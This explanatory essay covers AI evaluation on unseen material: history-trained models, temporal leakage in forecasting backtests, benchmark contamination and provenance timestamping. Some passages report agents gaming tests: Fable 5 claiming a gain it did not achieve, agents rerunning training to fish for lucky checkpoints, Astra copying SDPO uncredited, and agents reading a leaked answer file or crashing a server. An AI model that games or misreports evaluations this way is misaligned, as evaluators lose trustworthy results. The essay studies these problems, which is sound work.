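Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be too generous, because a model that makes the right change in only one attempt in 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Still, talkie wrote a working program in a language it had never seen, and it can't have remembered the answer.

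### Roosevelt in 1930

A history model is useful only if its training text stops at its cutoff date. Levine's team ran a program over the documents to find phrases that didn't belong before 1931, but some later material got through. When someone asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. It dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933, but it couldn't have named the laws without later text.

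The researchers attribute this knowledge to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the 13-billion one in another. They report that the larger model also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can come from a modern book with the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or from an old book with a later introduction or footnotes.

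Training talkie to hold a conversation introduced more modern influence. Levine and his co-authors began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, whose regular structure let them turn the text into questions and answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's replies and trained it towards higher ratings, which rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, the smaller version answered in listicles. The base model is therefore a better guide than the chat version to what a model can learn from pre-1931 text.

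Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September they still described the release on their website as planned for "this summer", and there was no sign of one by early December.

### What bad transcription costs

Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so every page that talkie was trained on had to be transcribed. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text, did most of the transcription. It works poorly on worn type and complicated layouts. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Dorothy" became "Dor(|tliy".

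Levine's team measured the damage from OCR errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary OCR text had about 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes inserted modern facts. Such insertions are worse for a history model than gibberish, and Cassiodorus saw the same danger in correctors who guessed. The talkie team is building its own OCR system for historical text.

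An auditor who uses old newspapers as an answer key faces the same choice of transcription. A careful reader who sees "Dor(|tliy" will go back to the page image, but probably won't do so for a wrong name or date that looks plausible. It therefore helps to keep the images as well as the text.

### A model that stops before the First World War

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model built with stricter controls. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Institutional Books supplied 97.7% of the text. The rest included British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

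Luo's team removed web addresses, publishers' details and library stamps such as "Harvard College Library". These are easy to overlook, and an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google". The team also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that modern vocabulary wouldn't influence how the text was split.

Luo and colleagues took the most care in teaching the model to answer questions. Every answer in the training examples had to come from a passage written before 1914. It could use only words from that passage, plus common grammatical words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke that rule. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. The team then trained their own 1913 model to write questions, which gave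 them 287,860 more examples. The word restriction keeps modern wording out of the answers, although an AI judge still chose which examples to keep.

To test the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each description surprised the model. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

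In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. If a model gives a 60-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the score is 1. If it gives a less expected description of the same length a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰, the score is 1.5. Dividing by length in bytes lets researchers compare short and long descriptions, and models with different tokenizers.

The history models' surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates and stayed higher afterwards. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such rise. Levine's team found a similar pattern when they gave talkie nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. The rise was especially large for the 1950s and 1960s.

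An average like this can hide a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. They counted answers under a strict rule, which required the right year and some information beyond the question, and a looser rule, which required only correct additional information.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
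|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on the larger set of examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low leakage rates are weaker evidence of clean training data than they appear. TypewriterLM recalls little about the events its training data should cover, so it would probably fail to recall many leaked events too. Talkie scored zero on later events under the strict rule, even though its developers had found leaks.

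Luo's team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misinterpreted dates in library catalogues. The catalogue date for a book was its year of printing, but for a journal it could be the year of the first issue. Luo's filter treated both as the year of printing, so a journal volume from the 1960s could pass as Victorian.

### How later information gets into a backtest

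People who test models' forecasting have the same problem on a scale of months. Questions about future events may take months or years to resolve, so many testers run a backtest, in which they pick a past date, ask the model to predict something that happened after it, and score the answer immediately. A backtest has temporal leakage if the model can draw on information from after the chosen date.

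The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Researchers often let the model search the web and use the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026) tested such filtering on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, collecting about 100 pages for each.

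| Share of questions with at least one page that had | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the date | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

One question, dated November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was irrelevant but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another question was whether there would be a war between the US and Iran by 2024. A CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries gave away the answer because it ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

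El Lahib and colleagues then had a model make forecasts with different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.24 with pages that had no later information and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. The clean pages didn't help, since the model also scored 0.24 without them. The gap between 0.24 and 0.11 overstates the effect of leakage on a typical backtest, because the search had found the answer to all 93 questions they used, and they gave the model the leaking pages without the hundred or so others.

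Filtering by content as well as date works much better. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had a second model read each search result and discard those with later information. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining results, 137 still contained some.

Four models also answered 300 questions with the date filter alone and with the content filter added. They scored 13 to 16 points higher out of 100 with the date filter alone. The best and worst of 27 model configurations were 11 points apart in the main test, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model. But leakage doesn't explain the whole difference between filters, because the content filter removed more than half of the results, including some legitimate ones such as schedules for future events.

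A frozen copy of the web from the right date would avoid most of these problems, provided an archive had made one, but later knowledge could still affect which pages a search engine ranks first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that Google doesn't go back to its 2022 ranking system when a user asks for pages from 2022.

### When the leak is in the model's memory

Models with no web access may still have learned the outcome of a question they are asked to forecast in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fixes this, using nine models and 477 questions. The models did much better on questions whose outcomes they could have learned than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything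 from after the date, even when the forecasts were suspiciously good, so reading it didn't help either.

The other 52% isn't necessarily remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on events that happened after their training ended, so none could have known the results. Four still did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones. Events soon after a model's cutoff are easier to predict because the model knows about the world just before them. Researchers who compare scores before and after a cutoff can mistake this effect for leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that researchers can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

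To measure leakage directly, the researchers introduced it deliberately by training two copies of a model on extra documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same for both copies, except that one copy's included the outcomes. One document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063.

Partial memory helps so much because the Brier score squares the error. Suppose an event happened, and a forecast made without any memory of the outcome would have given it 40%. The score is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. More generally, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth reduces the score by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)². The planted leaks fit this formula fairly well, though it overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions.

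Zhang and Stadie also tested commercial models for leakage by looking for a sudden drop in performance at each model's cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, while remembered outcomes should stop there. GPT-5.5's performance fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that other OpenAI models had made in real time. Only 60 questions came from before that date, and the drop can include side effects of leakage as well as remembered answers. Five other models that had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage when compared with models that had similar knowledge of recent events, but the method could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

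In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split three models' explanations into separate claims, estimated how much each claim affected the forecast, and checked when it became public. On older questions, leaked claims accounted for 1.0% to 5.2% of the total influence when the models relied on memory, and 4.7% to 13.1% when they could also use date-filtered search. Leakage was therefore higher with search, at least in the written explanations. The method can't detect a memory that changes a forecast without appearing in the explanation, which is what Li and colleagues seem to have found.

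### What small history models can show about large ones

Luo and colleagues gave base models two multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 25%. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and HellaSwag has questions about how an everyday situation is likely to continue. The researchers kept only the HellaSwag situations that would have made sense in earlier centuries, such as cooking or fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s.

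| Model | Text no later than | Parameters | School science | Everyday situations, modern wording | Everyday situations, older wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The older wording raised TypewriterLM's scores and lowered those of the modern models, so part of the gap on ordinary benchmarks comes from unfamiliar language. Even so, talkie is only about as good as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and is well behind Qwen3-4B, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

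The failures of history models are therefore very weak evidence about frontier models. Talkie's poor programming doesn't show that stronger models write code by memorising it, because a modern model of talkie's quality would be bad at most things too. Successes are more informative. If a small model can adapt a program without having read any code, learning from a few examples in the prompt doesn't always depend on having seen that kind of material before. A larger model can presumably do at least as much. Comparing talkie with its modern twin is also a fair test of how the training text affects a model, at least at that size.

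Scaling up will help, but the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much better than talkie but still years behind the frontier.

A clean model also can't replace a frontier model in a backtest. Its training data would have to end before the earliest question, and Zhang and Stadie point out that this would make it too out of date to show how well the frontier model forecasts without leaked information.

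A more realistic use is to measure how well a model can guess without knowing the answer. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate version for each year's cutoff. They gave the models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a strong quarter than to a weak one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The version whose text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it can't have known about. A researcher who assumed that an ignorant model would score 0.5 might have mistaken the higher score for evidence of memory.

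Six of seven modern models still beat ChronoGPT when each quarter's forecast came from a ChronoGPT version whose training data couldn't have included the result. This is better evidence that the modern models had memorized something. When the modern models used central-bank documents to help forecast growth, any advantage from memorization was too small to detect. The test could reliably detect a difference in forecast error of about 9% to 13%, so a smaller advantage remains possible.

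Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a history model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of originality, but only if no later text had leaked into the training data. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* published an early account of Einstein's theory in English in 1916. The journal began in 1827, so a filter that dated every issue by the first one would let that account through.

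## Tests and audits built on human work the model has not seen

History models are too weak to stand in for frontier models. To test a frontier model on work it hasn't seen, people have to find material outside its training data. They have used unpublished research, unscanned documents, private question sets and events that hadn't happened yet.

### Grading by the authors of an unpublished paper

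In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on the main question of a research paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle them reliably.

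The authors wrote out their question without hinting at how they had answered it. Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The authors' findings weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up. The authors reviewed the agent's paper on a conference scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").

The paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. The agents had debugged their own computing problems and run hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found the agents' first ideas similar to the ones the reviewers themselves had started with. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote papers reporting that the ideas had failed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after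 trying only a few.

Kirgis's team repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software to check whether the original software had caused the mistakes. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it did find a suitable real-world dataset.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and are co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they would like the core team to include "adversarial collaborators" in future.

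Bias probably didn't decide these two cases, because an AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. A closer case would need a better check, such as having the authors also grade a human team's attempt at the same question without knowing which paper was which.

Ordinary blind review isn't clearly better. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the researchers who took part in *TASTE* also disagreed often. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

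Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and stronger models have come out since. The paper on personas is now public, so its question is no longer a clean test for models trained after its release.

### A test that expired before its results came out

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of time on AI chips. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was newer than the agents' training data, but it was already online, so Epoch cut off their internet access.

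Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement over an existing method each agent achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 70, a new method that scored 53 would have achieved 15% of the improvement. An agent could have matched SDPO's score with a completely different method.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Kirgis and colleagues had left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research, and those limits may have affected its result here too.

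Before Epoch finished writing up the results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both had more recent training data that probably included the SDPO paper. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without giving credit. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

For these models, the task had become a test of whether they could carry out a known idea. That ability is still worth testing, and neither model fully matched the original paper. But Epoch needs a newer paper each time it wants to test whether the latest models can come up with the idea themselves.

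### Newly scanned dissertations

Libraries hold a great deal of writing that nobody has scanned, so models are unlikely to have seen it. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (Arana-Catania and Jefferies, 2026) tested five models on 87 dissertations that the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford had just scanned. Most were European and from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Each model had to write a catalogue record for each dissertation from images of its pages. The library's existing card catalogue of the collection served as the answer key.

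Arana-Catania and Jefferies thought it very unlikely that the texts were already online. They are probably right, but universities often had such dissertations printed, so another library may have scanned its own copy or published a catalogue record.

The answer key wasn't entirely human. GPT-4.1 transcribed the cards, and it was also one of the five models in the test. A second answer key consisted of fuller records that cataloguers had recently made for 13 of the dissertations. One of the measures was word overlap, the number of different words that appear in both records divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages for records in MARC, a standard library format:

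| Model | Overlap with the 87 cards | Overlap with the 13 fuller records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.332 | 0.124 |
| GPT-5 | 0.315 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.262 | 0.100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.253 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 | 0.136 |

GPT-4.1 ranked last against the cards it had transcribed and first against the fuller records, possibly because the measure penalises detail the card lacks. Suppose a card has 20 different words. A record with 18 of them and nothing else scores 18/20, or 0.9, but a record with all 20 and another 20 correct words scores 20/40, or 0.5. If GPT-4.1 wrote longer records, it would score lower against the cards and higher against the fuller records. But with only 13 dissertations and such small differences, the new order could also be due to chance.

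Some errors would be hard to catch with either key. GPT-4.1, given only the title page of a 1759 Leiden dissertation, recorded that the book had no page numbers and was 22 cm tall. Both claims look normal in a catalogue, but someone with the book could check them in a minute.

Unfamiliar material may make history tests much harder for models. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that models' performance collapsed on the ones without leaked questions. But performance also fell as the tests moved from Western to world history and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse came from removing leaked questions.

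### How private questions wear out

A public test can quickly become useless. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), it stopped using the test because problems had leaked into training data and the scoring was flawed. Testers keep questions private to make them last longer, but they still have to show those questions to a model to use them.

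Testing most leading models means sending the questions to the developer's servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that testers have to trust the developer not to store the questions, and trust every researcher who handles them not to make a mistake. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that its team made such a mistake early in the project, when it ran some of its about 50 private physics problems in OpenAI's ordinary chat interface. OpenAI added those chats to its training data, but not questions sent through its programming interface, which the team generally used.

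A company can also gain access to a private test of its own models by funding it. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

A leak can show up in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks at Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark that doesn't show agents its grading rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the grading program checks. Getting all four right suggests that the model had seen the rules, although a musician could guess sensible ranges. According to an AI judge, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63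 tasks in normal use, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

Testers can look for signs of leakage by changing familiar tasks. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. On the altered versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be due to the changes making the tasks harder rather than to leakage.

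Another option is to publish half the questions and keep the rest private, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does. A model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it. Outsiders can also reproduce the results for the public half, but they have to take the private results on trust.

Even if a test file is private, a model with web access can find the answers online when the questions come from old exams or software bugs that people have already solved in public.

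Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this on six public medical benchmarks. On one, MedMCQA, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72.5% without the web and 87.3% with it. The agent came across a page with both the question and the answer for about 24% of the questions. Leaving those questions out would lower its score with the web to about 85%, so finding the answers explains only a small part of the improvement. It may explain somewhat more, because the detector used to identify such cases missed about a sixth of them when people checked it on another benchmark.

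How common the problem is also depends on the agent. On MedQA, an older test, Tongyi found a page with the answer for under 3% of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such a page for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues sampled.

Turning off the web helps, but it isn't always enough. NIST found that agents had discovered the answer to one hacking exercise in a settings file left within their reach. Keeping a test private also doesn't fix a bad scoring rule. In NIST's private version of another hacking test, some models achieved the required effect without using the intended security flaw. For instance, sending a server endless random data could crash it.

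Repeated scoring can make a test less reliable even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on 300 private questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 2.3 points. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 84% on average. Closely related versions tend to get the same questions right, which would bring the highest score closer to 80%.

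Developers do try out many versions of a model. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. The agents in Epoch's experiment did something similar by themselves. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which let them benefit from lucky results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Owen and Bye excluded these gains. A tester can avoid the problem by making the developer choose one version, then scoring it once on questions that nobody used to make the choice.

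### Questions about events that haven't happened

A model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, regularly gives models new questions about topics such as conflicts and economic figures, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In its first comparison, expert human forecasters did better than the best model. That was two years ago, so it is weak evidence about current models.

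These questions still depend on human records, because someone has to report what happened. The tester should specify in advance which source and which version of it will count. If the question is whether the economy will grow by more than 2%, the answer could be yes based on a first official estimate of 2.1% and no after a later revision to 1.9%.

A model with web access can also copy other people's forecasts. If a betting site gives a candidate a 70% chance and the model does too, a good score may show only that the model found the site. If the tester records the site's odds when the model makes its forecast, the tester can later check whether the model was more accurate than the site.

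It takes many questions to tell good forecasters apart. Suppose every event has an even chance of happening. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each question, where lower is better. Another, who is always ten points off and answers 40% or 60%, gets 0.16 when lucky and 0.36 when unlucky, for an average of 0.26. After 100 independent questions, the worse forecaster will be ahead about one time in seven. After 400, this happens only about 2% of the time. Many real questions aren't independent, since ten questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire.

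The main drawback is that a test takes as long as its forecasts look ahead. That may be only a month, but a test of ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and by then the model will be long out of date. Once the events have happened, the questions are suitable only for backtests, which are prone to leakage.

### Checking a memoir against a life

Private records can also help audit text an AI has already written. In the summer of 2025, Heather Renze used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 short entries about her life, one for each day of the year. The documented instructions gave the models a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her personal records. Renze had each day's main anecdote checked before publication and reports the results in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026).

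The evidence included two memoirs, a list of anecdotes, and about 353,000 words of her published writing and talks. Renze excluded the AI-written entries, a shortened edition of them, and her saved ChatGPT conversations. Including them would have made the audit circular, because the shortened edition repeats any scenes the models invented.

| Result | Days |
|---|---|
| The records support the specific scene | 12 |
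| Real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 |
| No support in the records | 108 |
| The records contradict the entry | 19 |

Of the 366 entries, 354 (96.7%) failed the check. Some of them may still be true, because many true events leave no record. The 19 contradicted entries are stronger evidence of error. The false claims that kept recurring in the book included children Renze doesn't have and a car crash in adulthood. The serious accident in her records happened in her teens.

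The models had to write about private events without access to the records, so the high failure rate isn't surprising, and it is a poor guide to how often AI gets facts wrong when it has the relevant documents. Renze therefore ran a fairer test on 60 of the days with newer models. Given the original kind of instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no supported scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and was told to use only what they supported, 10 of its 60 scenes passed. The raters saw only excerpts too, so they may have missed support for some of the scenes that failed.

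People did very little of the checking. AI agents built on Claude assigned all the original verdicts, and Renze made written rulings on just four points. An early version of her paper described the verdicts as entirely human work, until an outside reviewer caught the mistake. Two more AI raters each rechecked a sample of 60 days, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the originals in 95% and 98% of cases. These rates are weak evidence of reliability, because a rater who failed every entry without reading it would agree about 97% of the time. The raters agreed much less on the type of failure.

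Nearly nine in ten of the audit's citations are to the memoirs or the list of anecdotes, all of which Renze controlled. These records don't contain the chatbot's inventions, but they may repeat any mistakes in her memory. An employer's files or letters from the time would be more independent, and having a person compare the entries with them would improve the audit, at least for the disputed scenes.

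Renze published each day's date and verdict but withheld the entries, because posting them would spread unverified and false claims about a named person. Other researchers can recalculate the totals, but they can't check most of the verdicts.

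## Proving when a record was made, that it is unaltered and that a person made it

An outsider repeating Heather Renze's audit in 2050 would have to know that the memoirs were the same files she had used, that they were older than the chatbot's book, and that she had written them herself. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, a file may be unchanged since the day a chatbot wrote it, and a real diary may have a false date.

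### Confirming one document out of four

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who writes down a file's hash today can compute it again in 2050, and if the two strings match, the file hasn't changed.

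An archive with a million files would have a million hashes to protect. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle found a way to combine them into one. Suppose a town clerk has four documents:

```
               root = h(E, F)
              /              \
       E = h(A, B)        F = h(C, D)
        /      \           /      \
       A        B         C        D
    minutes  voting    court     letter
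             notice    judgment
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of the documents, and h(A, B) is the hash of A followed by B. The clerk publishes only the root. To confirm the voting notice, a checker needs the notice, A, F and the published root. The checker computes B from the notice, E from A and B, and the root from E and F, then compares the result with the published one. The other three documents can stay private. Changing a deadline in the notice would change B, and therefore E and the root.

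The proof stays short as the collection grows. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) that the number of extra hashes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents, so four documents require two and a million require 20.

The checker has to get the root from somewhere a forger can't alter it, because anyone who can replace both the notice and the root can make them match. A hash check also fails after harmless changes, such as converting the notice to a newer file format, so an archive that converts its files should keep the originals too.

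### Libraries that check one another's copies

A hash can reveal damage, but repairing the damage takes another copy. Stanford University started the LOCKSS system ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") in 1998 so that libraries could hold their own copies of online journals. In *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues describe how the libraries' computers check one another. About every three months, each computer invites a random sample of libraries, typically 20, that hold the same year of a journal to compare copies, and sends them a random number. Each library hashes that number together with its own copy and returns the result. The random number stops a library that has lost its copy from sending back an old hash.

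The computer needs at least ten replies. If 80% or more agree with its own copy, it does nothing. If 80% or more disagree, it treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the other computers and checks again. Any split in between, such as 12 to 8, sets off an alarm for a person to investigate.

An attacker would therefore have to change most of the copies without causing a split. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (2003), Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues simulated an attacker who instantly took over a third of the computers. Years of further attack raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%. But the researchers assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the software. Reich and Rosenthal, who founded LOCKSS, acknowledge in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025)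 that this never happened, so one flaw in the software could affect every library.

The votes also can't correct an error that was already in the journal when the libraries collected it, because every copy would have it. They protect well against later loss. *Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal founded in 1973, stopped publishing in 2023 and vanished from its publisher's website, so even subscribers lost access. Eleven libraries had identical copies through CLOCKSS, an archive that uses the same software and is run jointly by publishers and libraries. In June 2024, Edinburgh and Stanford put all 106 volumes online for anyone to read.

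### How to date a file

A simple timestamping service could keep a dated copy of everything its customers sent. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, objected that such a service could read its customers' secrets and might lose their files. They suggested that customers send only a hash. The service would add the date and a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. This solves both problems, but a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

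Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates, so that each one includes information from the one before it. To insert a document between certificates 500 and 501, the service would have to change certificate 501, which a customer already has. The service could still invent a whole chain of certificates, but the chain would have to be longer than a suspicious investigator would be willing to check.

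A year later, they and Dave Bayer proposed combining each day's hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with one of Surety's hashes in *The New York Times*.

Many current services follow RFC 3161, a 2001 internet standard in which an authority signs the hash and the time. Signing takes seconds, and EU law presumes that stamps from approved providers are accurate, but users have to trust the provider. OpenTimestamps, a free service launched in 2016, puts the root of a Merkle tree into Bitcoin's public ledger. Thousands of computers keep copies of that ledger, so rewriting an old entry would be extremely difficult.

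A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date. It doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents are true, and a chatbot's invented diary can be timestamped just like a real one. People can also reveal only some of their timestamped files. Someone could timestamp ten predictions, each naming a different election winner, and later show only the correct one.

Routine stamping makes records harder to tamper with. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company hash every document it produces, list the hashes in a daily log and stamp the log. An investigator could then detect altered or missing documents. By the time anyone knew which documents were incriminating, it would be too late to change them without detection.

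### Why a stamp made today can't show that a file existed in 2021

If an auditor finds a file that appears to be a county's 2021 voting guide, a timestamp from December 2026 would show only that the file existed then. A guide that a chatbot wrote that morning could get the same timestamp.

To show that the guide existed in 2021, the auditor needs something that dates from 2021 and depends on the guide's contents. The best evidence would be a hash published at the time. A web archive's copy is nearly as good, provided the auditor can trust the archive's own record of when it collected the page. A printed copy in a library also works, and several are better. Clifford Lynch, whom Reich and Rosenthal quote, explained in 1994 that printed works are hard to backdate or revise because many separate institutions have copies with the publication date on them.

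A record's contents can help establish the earliest date it could have been made. For example, a guide that names a candidate who entered the race in June can't be older than June. But the contents can't establish the latest possible date, because someone writing now could make a record look like it was made in 2021 by leaving out everything that happened afterward.

Timestamping old collections now is still worthwhile because it can reveal later alterations, including those by people who don't yet have a reason to make them. It can't prove that the collections predate ChatGPT.

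### Evidence that a person wrote something

No hash or timestamp can show that a person wrote a text, and detectors of AI text aren't reliable enough to settle individual cases. The alternatives establish different things:

| Evidence | What it can establish | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proof of a date before late 2022 | Very probably human writing | Forge the proof of the date |
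| Signed statement by the author | A named person takes responsibility | Lie |
| Recording of keystrokes | Someone typed the text | Copy an AI text from a second screen |
| Supervised writing | Someone wrote it without visible help | Memorise an AI text beforehand |
| Credential attached by a camera | A particular device signed the image | Photograph a screen |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct person opened the account | Post AI text, or sell the account |

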